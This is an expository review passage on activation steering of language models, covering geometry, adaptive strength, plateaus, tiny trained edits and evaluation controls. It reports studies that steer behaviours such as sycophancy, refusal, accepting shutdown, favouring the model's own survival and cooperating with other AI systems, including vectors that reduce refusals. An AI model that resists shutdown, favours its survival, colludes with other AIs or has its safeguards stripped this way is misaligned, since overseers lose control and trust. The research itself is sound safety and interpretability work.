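Adding a vector to an activation usually turns the activation towards the vector and makes it longer. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the added vector, also of length 10, is at a right angle to it. The result has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the vector and a length of 14.1. If the activation had length 40, the same vector would turn it much less, to a cosine similarity of 0.24, and lengthen it only to 41.2. The same value of α can therefore have very different effects on tokens whose activations differ in length.

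Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated changes in an activation's direction from changes in its length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They first trained simple linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, toxicity or sentiment from the activations. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the length did little better than guessing. So for these concepts, the direction contains nearly all the information a linear classifier can use.

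Aparin and Gaintseva then set the direction and the length independently. Let r be the old length, u the steering direction at length 1, and t the part of the old direction at a right angle to u, also scaled to length 1. The edited activation is

k × r × (c u + √(1 − c²) t)

where c is the chosen cosine similarity with u, and k is the ratio of new length to old. With c = 0.7, a strong edit, keeping the old length (k = 1) often damaged the text badly. Making the activation 1.2 times as long lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. The scores for the steered behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried. Since 1.2 was the largest value of k in the test, a longer activation might have done better still.

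They suggest that an activation of fixed length has limited room, so a strong concept leaves less space for other information. Under the formula, if the old activation was at a right angle to u, setting c to 0.7 and k to 1 shrinks everything else in it to 71% of its former size. With k = 1.2, everything else shrinks to 86%. Adding a vector until the cosine reaches 0.7 corresponds to k = 1.4 and leaves the rest at full size.

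The problem with this explanation is that a transformer rescales activations before each layer processes them, so the next layer receives practically the same input whether k is 1 or 1.2. Length matters only because layers add their outputs to the activation as it was before rescaling, and the same output changes the direction of a longer activation less. Perhaps the extra length limits the damage to the text from layers that handle unusual inputs badly.

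Extra length also doesn't help with every method. When Aparin and Gaintseva added a vector at one fixed strength, shrinking the result back to its original length made little difference. Length had a large effect when they forced every token to the same high cosine similarity. It may therefore matter mainly when an edit sharply rotates all activations.

### Letting the input set the strength

The log-odds account implies that no single strength suits all prompts. With a = 1.5, a prompt that starts at log-odds of −4 needs a strength of 2.7 to give the behaviour a 50% probability, while one that starts at −10 needs 6.7. A strength of 6.7 may lie beyond the range where steering works, and it would be far too strong for the first prompt. The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has a similar implication, because the strength at which a token's probability peaks varies with context.

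Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, therefore compute the strength from the activation itself:

h ← h + (q·h + q₀) u

The steering direction u stays fixed. The list q, called a sensing vector, and the number q₀ determine how far to move along u at each token. If all entries of q are zero, the method reduces to ordinary steering with strength q₀. Wang and colleagues improved on GPT-6 Astra's repair of the looping model in the same way.

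For each task, Hsu and colleagues derived u from 50 to 200 labelled prompts. They then trained q and q₀ at every layer by gradient descent on ten prompts with model answers. The eleven tasks included solving maths problems step by step, translating, avoiding repetition, and refusing or not refusing harmful requests, all without an instruction in the prompt. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent. The last two columns show results with a random direction instead of the steering direction.

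| Model | Fixed strength | Strength from input | Random direction, fixed strength | Random direction, strength from input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 86.5 | 32.0 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 83.6 | 24.7 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4 | 88.0 | 35.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3 | 58.9 | 22.9 | 46.5 |

A variable strength improves on a fixed one mainly in the harder tasks. Averaged over the four models, accuracy rose from 42% to 76% on step-by-step mathematics and from 43% to 65% on translation. It was about the same for positive sentiment (86.0% and 87.5%) and fell from 82% to 77% for an ornate writing style. Apparently a fixed strength is enough when the whole reply should have the same quality. A variable strength also allows edits that a fixed one can't make. In one demonstration, the steered model wrote a positive text in one field of a structured reply and a negative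 text in another.

Tuning is also faster. It took about three minutes per task for Qwen2.5-7B, while a search over fixed strengths took an hour because it has to generate and score full replies at each strength.

Matching the strength to the input does not explain all of the improvement. The contextual method trains 4,097 numbers at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, while the fixed-strength method has one adjustable number shared by all layers. A simpler adaptive method, which uses a classifier to decide when to steer, did little better than a fixed strength in three of the four models and slightly worse in the smallest.

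At a fixed strength, random directions rarely steer the model successfully, so the choice of direction matters there. With a trained q, which makes the strength depend on the input, random directions recover much of the accuracy, and in Qwen they do better than a proper steering direction at fixed strength. The product q·h measures something about the current text, and the edit passes this measurement to later layers along u. Training can make that signal useful even if u had no connection with the task beforehand. Good results with an input-dependent strength are therefore weak evidence that the direction itself represents the behaviour.

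## How small can an intervention be and still change behaviour?

An intervention can be small because it moves an activation only a short distance, or because it takes only a few numbers to specify. If the distance is too short, the intervention may have little effect on later layers. But an intervention specified by very few numbers can still have a large effect if someone has found the right ones.

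### Plateaus and stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested how models respond to small pushes by moving step by step from one real activation to another. They ran a model on two prompts and took the last token's activation after the first layer from each run (A and B). Then they ran the first prompt again, replacing that activation with

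A + s(B − A)

for 50 values of s between 0 and 1. At each step they recorded how far the activation after the last layer had moved from its original value.

One prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", and the other replaced "very" with "in". As s rose to 1 in Qwen2-0.5B, the final activation barely moved at first, then changed abruptly, then stayed nearly constant. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions, while other researchers call them activation plateaus. With two similar prompts, one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust", the change was almost proportional to s. Janiak and colleagues think both activations lie in the same region. If so, the total change should also be small, but they scaled every curve to end at 1, so the curves don't show its size.

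On 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. In models with random weights, the output changed almost linearly, so plateaus must develop during training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. Later work did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

### How far an activation can turn

That later work is Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They turn an activation a towards a chosen direction and keep its length fixed:

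a(θ) = cos θ × a + sin θ × |a| × u

Here u is a unit vector perpendicular to a, and θ is the angle of rotation. The rotation moves the activation by 2 sin(θ/2) times its length, so rotations of 10°, 20° and 30° correspond to relative doses of about 0.17, 0.35 and 0.52.

Most experiments rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 and measured the change at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short web texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this change passes a threshold. For each pair of directions compared, the threshold is set at half the largest change that the weaker direction could produce. The response is therefore already large at the plateau-breaking angle, and some response begins at smaller angles.

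The main directions are differences between mean activations over at least 30 matched pairs of contexts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Rotating Gemma's activations by 30° towards poverty made it continue "The other day I met someone who" with a description of a man too poor to buy food. A 20° rotation towards the feminine end of the gender direction produced text that mentioned earrings and an engagement ring.

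Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim wanted to know whether models respond more readily to such directions than to mixtures of them. Suppose two directions break the plateau at angles θ₁ and θ₂, and a mixture of them breaks it at θ. They fitted the equation

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

where φ sets the mixture, from 0° for the first direction alone to 90° for the second alone. The exponent p measures how much the pure directions are favoured. If both break the plateau at 20° and p is 2, an equal mixture also breaks it at 20°. With a larger p, the mixture has to turn further.

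| Directions | Where they come from | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences of means | read from matched prompts | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | trained | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | trained | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
| Principal components | read from web texts | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Differences of random texts | read from web texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
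| Random | drawn at random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a large set. MELBO trains directions to have a large effect on later layers. The interval for MELBO overlaps those of the controls, so the evidence for MELBO is weaker. For differences of means, the mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and many changes to the set-up.

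The preference is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions that each break the plateau at 20° breaks it at 21°, compared with 29° if p were infinite. Single directions differ much more in their effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the response by KL divergence and found that the most effective directions produced up to about 70 times the response of the least effective.

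The test for this preference was motivated by a theory about how models store concepts. An activation with 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more concepts than that, their directions must overlap, so activating one concept also slightly activates others. According to the theory, later layers have to suppress this interference while still responding to real concepts, which would make p larger than 2. In a small artificial network with known concept directions, p was 3 to 3.4. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the true ones. The values for language models could therefore be low because differences of means only approximate the concepts' true directions.

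Plateaus might instead reflect a general robustness learned in training, or a tendency of later layers to pull unusual activations back to where activations normally lie. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high p also found some that didn't otherwise behave like concepts.

A plateau doesn't set a minimum size for steering. The study of moral reasoning mentioned at the start used relative doses of 0.09 to 0.14, which turn an activation by 5° to 8° if the vector is at a right angle to it. When two answers are almost equally likely, a small change can be enough to change which one the model gives. Plateaus are also weaker when fewer layers lie between the edit and the output.

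### What later layers do to an added vector

Because layers add to the residual stream, an added vector would stay there unchanged if later layers ignored it. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that it doesn't. They read vectors for concepts such as "origami" or "betrayal" from contrasting texts, added them to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared each later layer with an unedited run. They measured how much of the vector v remained by

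(h with the edit − h without it) · v / |v|

This quantity decayed exponentially over the later layers. If each layer removed 10% of what remained, for instance, 12% would be left after 20 layers.

The edited activation also turned back towards its original direction. This alone would be weak evidence of damping, because activations usually grow longer from layer to layer, so a fixed addition turns them less. But this growth can't explain why the difference along v shrank. For that to happen, later layers must add something that points against v.

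By then, the vector may already have affected other tokens. Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of five sentences at layer 2 and measured how attention from the prompt's last token changed. In layer 3, attention increased most towards the edited sentence for all 32 heads in every trial. In the last 12 layers, this happened in only 37% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. When asked which sentence had been edited, the model formed its answer gradually across layers. The answer decoded from layer 4 was right 28% of the time, rising to 72% at layer 20.

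When choosing among ten sentences, the model picked the right one up to 88% of the time if the edit was at layer 2, but did no better than chance if it was at layer 11 or later. Hahami and colleagues conclude that late edits leave too few layers for the model to use the signal. The later edits may also have been relatively weaker, because the researchers used the same range of vector lengths at every layer.

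An edit's effect can persist after its original direction has faded. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tracked how trained vectors changed the activations in later layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the layer after the edit, the changes at individual tokens had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the average change. The similarity fell over the next layers but stayed above 0.3, then rose again near the end. Vectors added at different layers produced similar average changes in the final activation, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 for every layer except the last. So the later layers turned these vectors into a fairly consistent change in another direction.

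### Searching for sensitive directions

If some directions affect later layers much more than others, a researcher can look for them without choosing a behaviour first. The layer-to-layer Jacobian describes how a later activation responds to small changes in an earlier one. It is a matrix J, with

Jᵢⱼ = rate of change of entry i of the later activation with respect to entry j of the earlier one

A small push δ to the earlier activation changes the later one by approximately Jδ. The most sensitive direction is therefore the unit vector v that makes Jv longest.

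Suppose activations have two numbers and J is

(2 1)
(1 2)

A push of (0.1, 0) changes the later activation by (0.2, 0.1), which has length 0.22. A push of the same length along (1, 1) causes a change of length 0.30, and one along (1, −1) causes a change of length 0.10, so the best direction in this example is three times as effective as the worst.

With 4,096 numbers per activation, J has almost 17 million entries, but a researcher doesn't need to write them out. The usual method, power iteration, starts with a random v and repeatedly replaces it with JᵀJv, scaled back to length 1. Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped, and backpropagation can compute the product directly. Each round increases the share of v that lies along the most sensitive direction. In the example, starting from (1, 0) gives (5, 4), then (41, 40), then (365, 364) before scaling, so v quickly approaches the direction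 (1, 1).

The Jacobian describes only the response to very small pushes around one activation, which on a plateau may be a poor guide to the response to a larger push. MELBO, which Mack and Turner published in 2024, therefore fixes the vector's length and adjusts its direction by gradient descent to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. Neither method needs examples of a wanted behaviour, but neither guarantees a useful one, since a large change in later activations might just produce broken text. The Jacobian also gives no basis for choosing between v and −v, because both cause changes of equal length, although they may have opposite effects on behaviour.

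### Thirteen trained numbers

The edits that adjust the fewest numbers are edits to the model's weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They raised its score from 76% to 91% by adjusting 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes in total.

Their method is a form of low-rank adaptation, which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds a simpler matrix to it. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits W into simple parts ordered by size, and they keep only the two largest. In the formula below, Vᵀ reduces an input to two numbers, one for each part, and UΣ turns two numbers back into a full output. The edited matrix is

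W′ = W + UΣ(t₁P₁ + t₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed two-by-two table of random numbers, and training adjusts only the t's. With a single t, the edit to a matrix has a fixed form, and t sets only its size and sign, much as α does for a steering vector.

Training only 13 numbers requires several matrices to share the same t. This Qwen model has 28 layers with seven matrices each, or 196 in total. One t for every 16 matrices would make 13, though Morris and colleagues don't give the grouping. Training these 13 numbers slightly changes billions of weights.

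The result depends heavily on how the model is trained. In supervised training, the model learns to predict every token of a provided solution. In the reinforcement learning used here, the model writes four solutions to each problem, and training makes the tokens of the correct ones more likely.

| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
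| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues argue that supervised training has to fit everything in a solution, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. A reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so the effects of irrelevant wording cancel out over many attempts. This is plausible, but the two methods also learned from different texts, since supervised training used solutions from the dataset and reinforcement learning used the model's own. Syed repaired the looping Qwen model with supervised training on the model's own correct answers, and constant vectors were enough to reproduce the effect. Trying the same kind of supervised training here would help separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the text.

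The size of the gain is also uncertain. In a second set of results, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 numbers. Most of the original 15-point gain was therefore possible without training, probably by changing the prompt or answer format. The harder tests are more convincing, although their starting scores come from another group's paper. With 13 numbers, the score on MATH-500 rose from 64.6% to 74.6%, and the average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Full training raised that average to 55.2%, so 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from full training.

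### One trained vector per layer

Sinii and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but trained ordinary steering vectors. They added a vector to the output of each layer, kept all the model's weights fixed, and rewarded correct answers to mathematical problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this requires training about 100,000 numbers, or 3,584 if only one layer gets a vector. The table gives average percentage scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

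| Condition | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| No vector, always the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Vector at layer 14 only | 40.0 | 24.0 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights trained | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The vectors do nearly as well as training all the weights. Part of their gain comes from making the model pick its most likely token more often. The models drew each token at random from their predicted probabilities, except in the second row, where they always picked the most likely one. That change alone gives Qwen more than a third of the vectors' gain, and Llama about 70% of it.

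A vector in Qwen's last layer alone raised average accuracy to 29.4%. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only make some tokens more likely and others less likely. It mostly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues started the answer with "To" and left out the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Specifying one token from Qwen's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so 17 bits of information achieved most of what the vector's 3,584 trained numbers did. In Llama the word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

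Vectors in earlier layers do more than this. One in Qwen's second-to-last layer also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution". It favoured line breaks that often come before a calculation, too. Much of its effect passed through the last layer's MLP.

Some trained vectors also work in related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-following version 94% of the gain it got from vectors trained on it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 74%. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse at mathematics.

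### Single neurons

An MLP adds a weighted sum Σ aⱼwⱼ to the residual stream. Each neuron contributes one term, a fixed column wⱼ multiplied by a value aⱼ that depends on the text. Every neuron is therefore a small steering mechanism, with wⱼ as its vector and aⱼ as its strength. A researcher can also add wⱼ directly at a chosen strength. Because wⱼ is already in the model's weights, it doesn't have to be extracted from a source context or trained for steering.

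Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by the texts that activate them and by what they add to the output. In open models, these neurons' vectors steered about as well as vectors from trained methods. To be useful for steering, a neuron should add one idea at a time, and the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in unrelated contexts, both when a prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

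Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* tested each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B by pushing it up and down and asking the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies kept, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it said it was a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

These edits involve a single neuron, but they are large. The added vector was 0.5 to 1.25 times the typical length of the activation, and the researchers kept the strongest push that still gave a coherent reply. Random vectors of the same length would be a useful comparison, since a push this large in almost any direction might disrupt the usual answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies, and no human has checked the labels. When the researchers repeated 580 clear cases under three computing setups, the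 result held in 536.

### Single entries of an activation

An edit can also change one number inside an attention head. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-2-7B-Chat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The experiment steered a quarter of the 128 numbers in the output of one layer-27 head, one at a time. Some raised accuracy and others lowered it. The best raised it from 70.52% to 74.53%, while a method that steers whole blocks of numbers reached 73.70%. Steering four helpful numbers together raised accuracy further, and adding two harmful ones reduced the gain.

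The 74.53% is the best of 32 attempts, so it may be partly luck. In an example where the right answer was "yes", the best number made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. If it does this on every question, it could raise accuracy by offsetting a bias towards "no", without making the model any better at telling which questions should be answered "yes".

Feng and colleagues also developed a way to choose the numbers in advance. They compare a good and a bad response to each of many prompts, and count how often each number is higher for the good one. A number that is higher in 90 of 100 pairs scores 0.9. They then multiply each of the highest-scoring numbers, at most 100 of them, by a factor based on its score. They report better results than methods that steer hundreds or thousands of numbers. Like a difference of means, this method relies on contrasting texts, but because it multiplies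 the numbers, the size of each change depends on the current input.

As written, the rule can push a number in the wrong direction. Suppose the number is usually −1 for good responses and −2 for bad ones. Because it is higher for good responses, the rule multiplies it by more than 1, which might turn −1 into −1.5 and move it closer to the value for bad responses.

Changing one number inside a head changes 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. A fixed matrix multiplies each of the head's 128 output numbers by its own column of 4,096 weights and adds up the results, so changing one number adds a multiple of a whole column to the residual stream. The size of an edit therefore depends on whether it is counted before or after the matrix.

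### Short signals from long searches

The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained contain at most 13 × 16 = 208 bits, enough for about 12 random tokens or the 25-byte sentence "Let's think step by step." The random tables in their method contain no mathematics, and the other fixed parts come from the model's own weights, so nearly everything the model needs to solve the problems must have been in its weights before this training. A few bits can be enough to select an ability, just as they can be enough to select a known task.

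Finding those bits took far more information than they contain. In a single training run, Morris and colleagues marked 90,000 solutions right or wrong, four for each of about 7,500 problems on each of three passes, and they tried seven learning rates. Likewise, specifying one neuron in Qwen3-8B and which direction to push it takes about 20 bits, but building the Neuron Persona Library took 1.9 million generated replies to find out what each push does. By contrast, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could get a direction from 30 pairs of short prompts, or 60 runs of the model, without generating any replies.

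Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the ability to solve the problems and mainly needed to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. The effect of starting an answer with "To" fits this explanation, and so does the difference between model families. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen's original training may have included similar problems, in which case the 13 numbers had to change less of its behaviour.

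## How large are the measured effects, and what else changes with them?

The size of a steering effect depends on what researchers measure. A steering vector can shift the odds between two answers without changing which one the model gives. It can also change multiple-choice answers but have little effect on what the model writes in conversation.

### Measuring an effect

Most studies use questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. The effect of steering on a prompt is then the change in the logit difference, which is the logit of that answer minus the logit of the other. This difference equals the log-odds between the two answers.

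Some researchers report the average change in probability instead, which is easier to read but also depends on the starting point. Both measures count only the two answer tokens, so neither would show whether the vector had made some other reply the most likely one.

Free text has no fixed answers to compare, so researchers usually have another language model score each reply, for example from 0 to 4 for how strongly it agrees with the user. The score is closer to what a user would notice, but it depends on the model that assigns it and the instructions that model is given.

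An effect is also hard to interpret unless we know the size of the edit that caused it, so Raj reports the relative dose η (the length of the added vector compared with that of a typical activation) alongside each strength.

### An average gain of 12 points

Raj's study, from November 2026, fixes every setting before the final test, so a lucky choice can't inflate the result. It covers four models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviours:

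- sycophancy, or agreeing with the user regardless of the facts
- refusal
- hallucination, or making things up
- accepting correction or shutdown
- favouring its own survival
- preferring quick rewards
- cooperating with other AI systems

Raj split the questions for each behaviour into three sets, using the first to compute the steering vector, the second to choose the layer and strength, and the third for the final test.

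For each model and behaviour, Raj looked for the steering strength that most increased the behaviour and the one that most decreased it, while keeping losses on three ability tests within a limit. The tests were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). With limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, there were 168 combinations. In some, only a strength of zero met the limit, and others led to the same choice, which left 109 different settings.

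These settings shifted the average probability of the behaviour by 0.124 in the intended direction on the final questions (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144). The shift was 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings, so choosing them that way hardly inflated the measured effect. The shift was about twice as large in Llama 2 and Mistral (0.17 and 0.16) as in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 (0.09 and 0.08).

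### Controls that are too easy or too similar

A gain of this kind might come from any sufficiently large disturbance. Raj therefore compared each setting with three kinds of control, using 20 vectors of each kind:

- **Norm-matched:** a random direction with the same length as the steering vector.
- **Label-shuffled:** a vector from the same pairs of examples, except that a coin toss decides which member of each pair to subtract from the other. It also has the same length.
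- **KL-matched:** a random direction, scaled until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does, as measured by KL divergence.

In every model, all three kinds of control vector had average gains close to zero, between −0.011 and 0.014. These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because a random or shuffled vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so its gains and losses tend to cancel out even if each is large. Comparing the steering vector with the 97.5th percentile of its controls is more informative. It beat that threshold in 96% of settings for norm-matched controls, 84% for KL-matched ones and 72.5% for label-shuffled ones. In Llama 3.1, the figure for label-shuffled controls was only 53%.

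In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) explain why shuffled vectors are much harder to beat. They compared a difference-of-means vector, meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, with 960 controls, all scaled to the same KL divergence on neutral prompts. The steering vector raised the logit difference by 4.23 on average.

Random directions turned out to be easy to beat. With thousands of numbers per activation, a random direction is nearly always at a right angle to any given vector. Their cosine similarity varies around zero with a spread of about 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the activation. That gives 0.016 for 4,096 values, and Luo and colleagues measured 0.014. None of their 320 random directions matched the steering vector's effect, but on average they had 26.5% of it, so some of the gain didn't require any particular direction. Raj's averages wouldn't show such an effect,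 because they combine settings that increase a behaviour with settings that decrease it, and a disturbance that always favours the same answer helps one and hurts the other.

Shuffled vectors have the opposite problem. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations of pair i, and u the direction of the average difference. A shuffled vector is the average of the dᵢ with random signs. For n pairs, its component along u typically has a size of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square, and its whole length is about rms(|dᵢ|)/√n. The √n cancels, so the typical cosine similarity between the shuffled vector and the steering vector is

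A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

Using more pairs doesn't make the shuffled vectors less similar. If every pair differed in exactly the same way, A would be 1, and each shuffled vector would be the steering vector or its reverse.

In Qwen3-14B, A was 0.61. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the steering vector, and 4 of the 320 had a larger effect than it did. Counting the steering vector itself, 5 of 321 vectors (1.6%) had an effect at least as large, so it failed the 1% limit that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. But those four vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with the steering vector, so they were nearly copies of it. Across 21 combinations of examples and layers in two Qwen models, the typical similarity ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

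Luo and colleagues also grouped all 960 controls by how closely they matched the steering vector.

| Cosine similarity with the steering vector | Share of its effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Direction matters, since vectors pointing the opposite way had the opposite effect. But a vector 73° away from the original (a cosine similarity of 0.30) still had almost three quarters of its effect. Showing that a vector beats random directions therefore doesn't show that it is the only right one, a problem known as non-identifiability. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model. The controls also had equal KL divergence rather than equal length, so a less disruptive vector could be longer. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting each control's cosine similarity along with its effect.

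### Losses outside the protected tests

Raj repeated the three ability tests with new questions. A setting passed if the 95% interval for its gain in behaviour lay above zero and the intervals for all three tests stayed within the permitted loss.

| Permitted loss | Settings with a nonzero strength | Kept both the effect and the abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
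| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 passed the ability tests. The other 15 may not have done real harm. Suppose an edit changes 60 of 1,500 answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the 95% interval extends about 1 percentage point in either direction, because 1.96 × √60 / 1,500 is 0.010. Such an edit would be on the borderline of failing, and Raj acknowledges that the low number of passes may partly reflect this uncertainty.

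Abilities not covered by the 3-point limit declined more. With the settings chosen to meet that limit, scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%, with larger increases at higher relative doses. The maths figure is imprecise because Raj used the same 64 problems each time, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions.

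The loss is likely larger in part because a maths solution takes many steps. A multiple-choice question requires only one choice, whereas the vector can cause an error at every token of a written solution. If it added a 0.1% risk of an unrecoverable error at each of 100 tokens, it would ruin about 10% of the solutions.

Steering one behaviour also changes others. Raj applied each vector at a relative dose of 0.20 and measured how much the probabilities of the other six behaviours changed. The average change was 0.036 at the most sensitive depth, a little less than halfway through the model, and 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths tested. Vectors with high cosine similarity tended to affect each other's behaviours in the same direction, but the correlation was weak (0.29).

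### From multiple choice to free text

Raj also had the models write replies to 24 prompts each for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, again with the settings for the 3-point limit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the replies from 0 to 4 without being told which came from a steered model.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
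| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only the sycophancy vector worked as intended in both directions. The refusal vector could reduce refusals but not increase them. The hallucination vector increased invented content in both directions, perhaps because any disturbance makes errors more likely.

The scores also leave out the worst failures. When Llama 3.1 was steered against refusal, its replies to 7 of the 24 prompts still hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens. The same happened with 5 prompts when it was steered towards hallucination. Raj removed these prompts before scoring.

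Changing the subject weakens the effect, even in multiple-choice tests. Raj built sycophancy vectors from opinions about language-technology research and tested them on political opinions, then did the reverse. Vectors with a clear effect on their own subject typically kept a little under half of that effect on the other. The hallucination vectors did better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where seven of eight had the intended effect, although the gains were modest (0.035 to 0.092).

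A steering vector can also improve a sycophancy score for the wrong reason. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user asserts something false and one in which the user is right. A vector against sycophancy should make the correct answer more likely in the first case and leave its probability unchanged in the second. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with two ways of scoring the answers. In all four comparisons, the vector made the correct answer more likely when the user was wrong. In three, it also made the correct answer less likely when the user was right, as if the model had become more inclined to contradict users in general.

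Three people also rated the models' written replies to such prompts. When the user was mistaken, steering led DeepSeek to state 11 more of the 64 facts correctly, but Qwen only one more. Neither model did worse when the user was right. Only Qwen had passed one of the scored comparisons, so the answer scores were a poor guide to what the models would write.

Luo and colleagues had planned to let a language model do most of the rating if it reached 0.80 on a measure of agreement with the human ratings, but it reached 0.56. Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings, so the figures in the table above are less certain than the multiple-choice results.

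### Self-description and behaviour

Many steering tests ask a model about itself. Bigelow and colleagues used personality statements, for example, and Raj used questions about accepting shutdown. A vector that changes these answers may not change what the model does.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this in four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The models played two gambling games, one with cards to turn over and one with a balloon to pump up, where each further step brings a larger reward but risks a loss. In separate runs, the models answered two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take risks. The researchers added the same vectors, at the same layers and strength, in the games and the questionnaires.

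The table gives median effects, measured relative to the spread of the effects that random directions had on the same test. The researchers counted an effect as real if it was more than 3.5 times that spread.

| Source of the vector | Games | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles that don't mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
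| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |

Vectors from descriptions of a person passed the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests and in none of the 40 game tests. Vectors from the model's own choices passed it in all 16 game tests but had little effect on the questionnaires. Because random directions may disturb one test more than another, the questionnaire and game results are not on quite the same scale. But the same pattern appeared in plain log-odds, and a higher strength didn't make either kind of vector work on both kinds of test.

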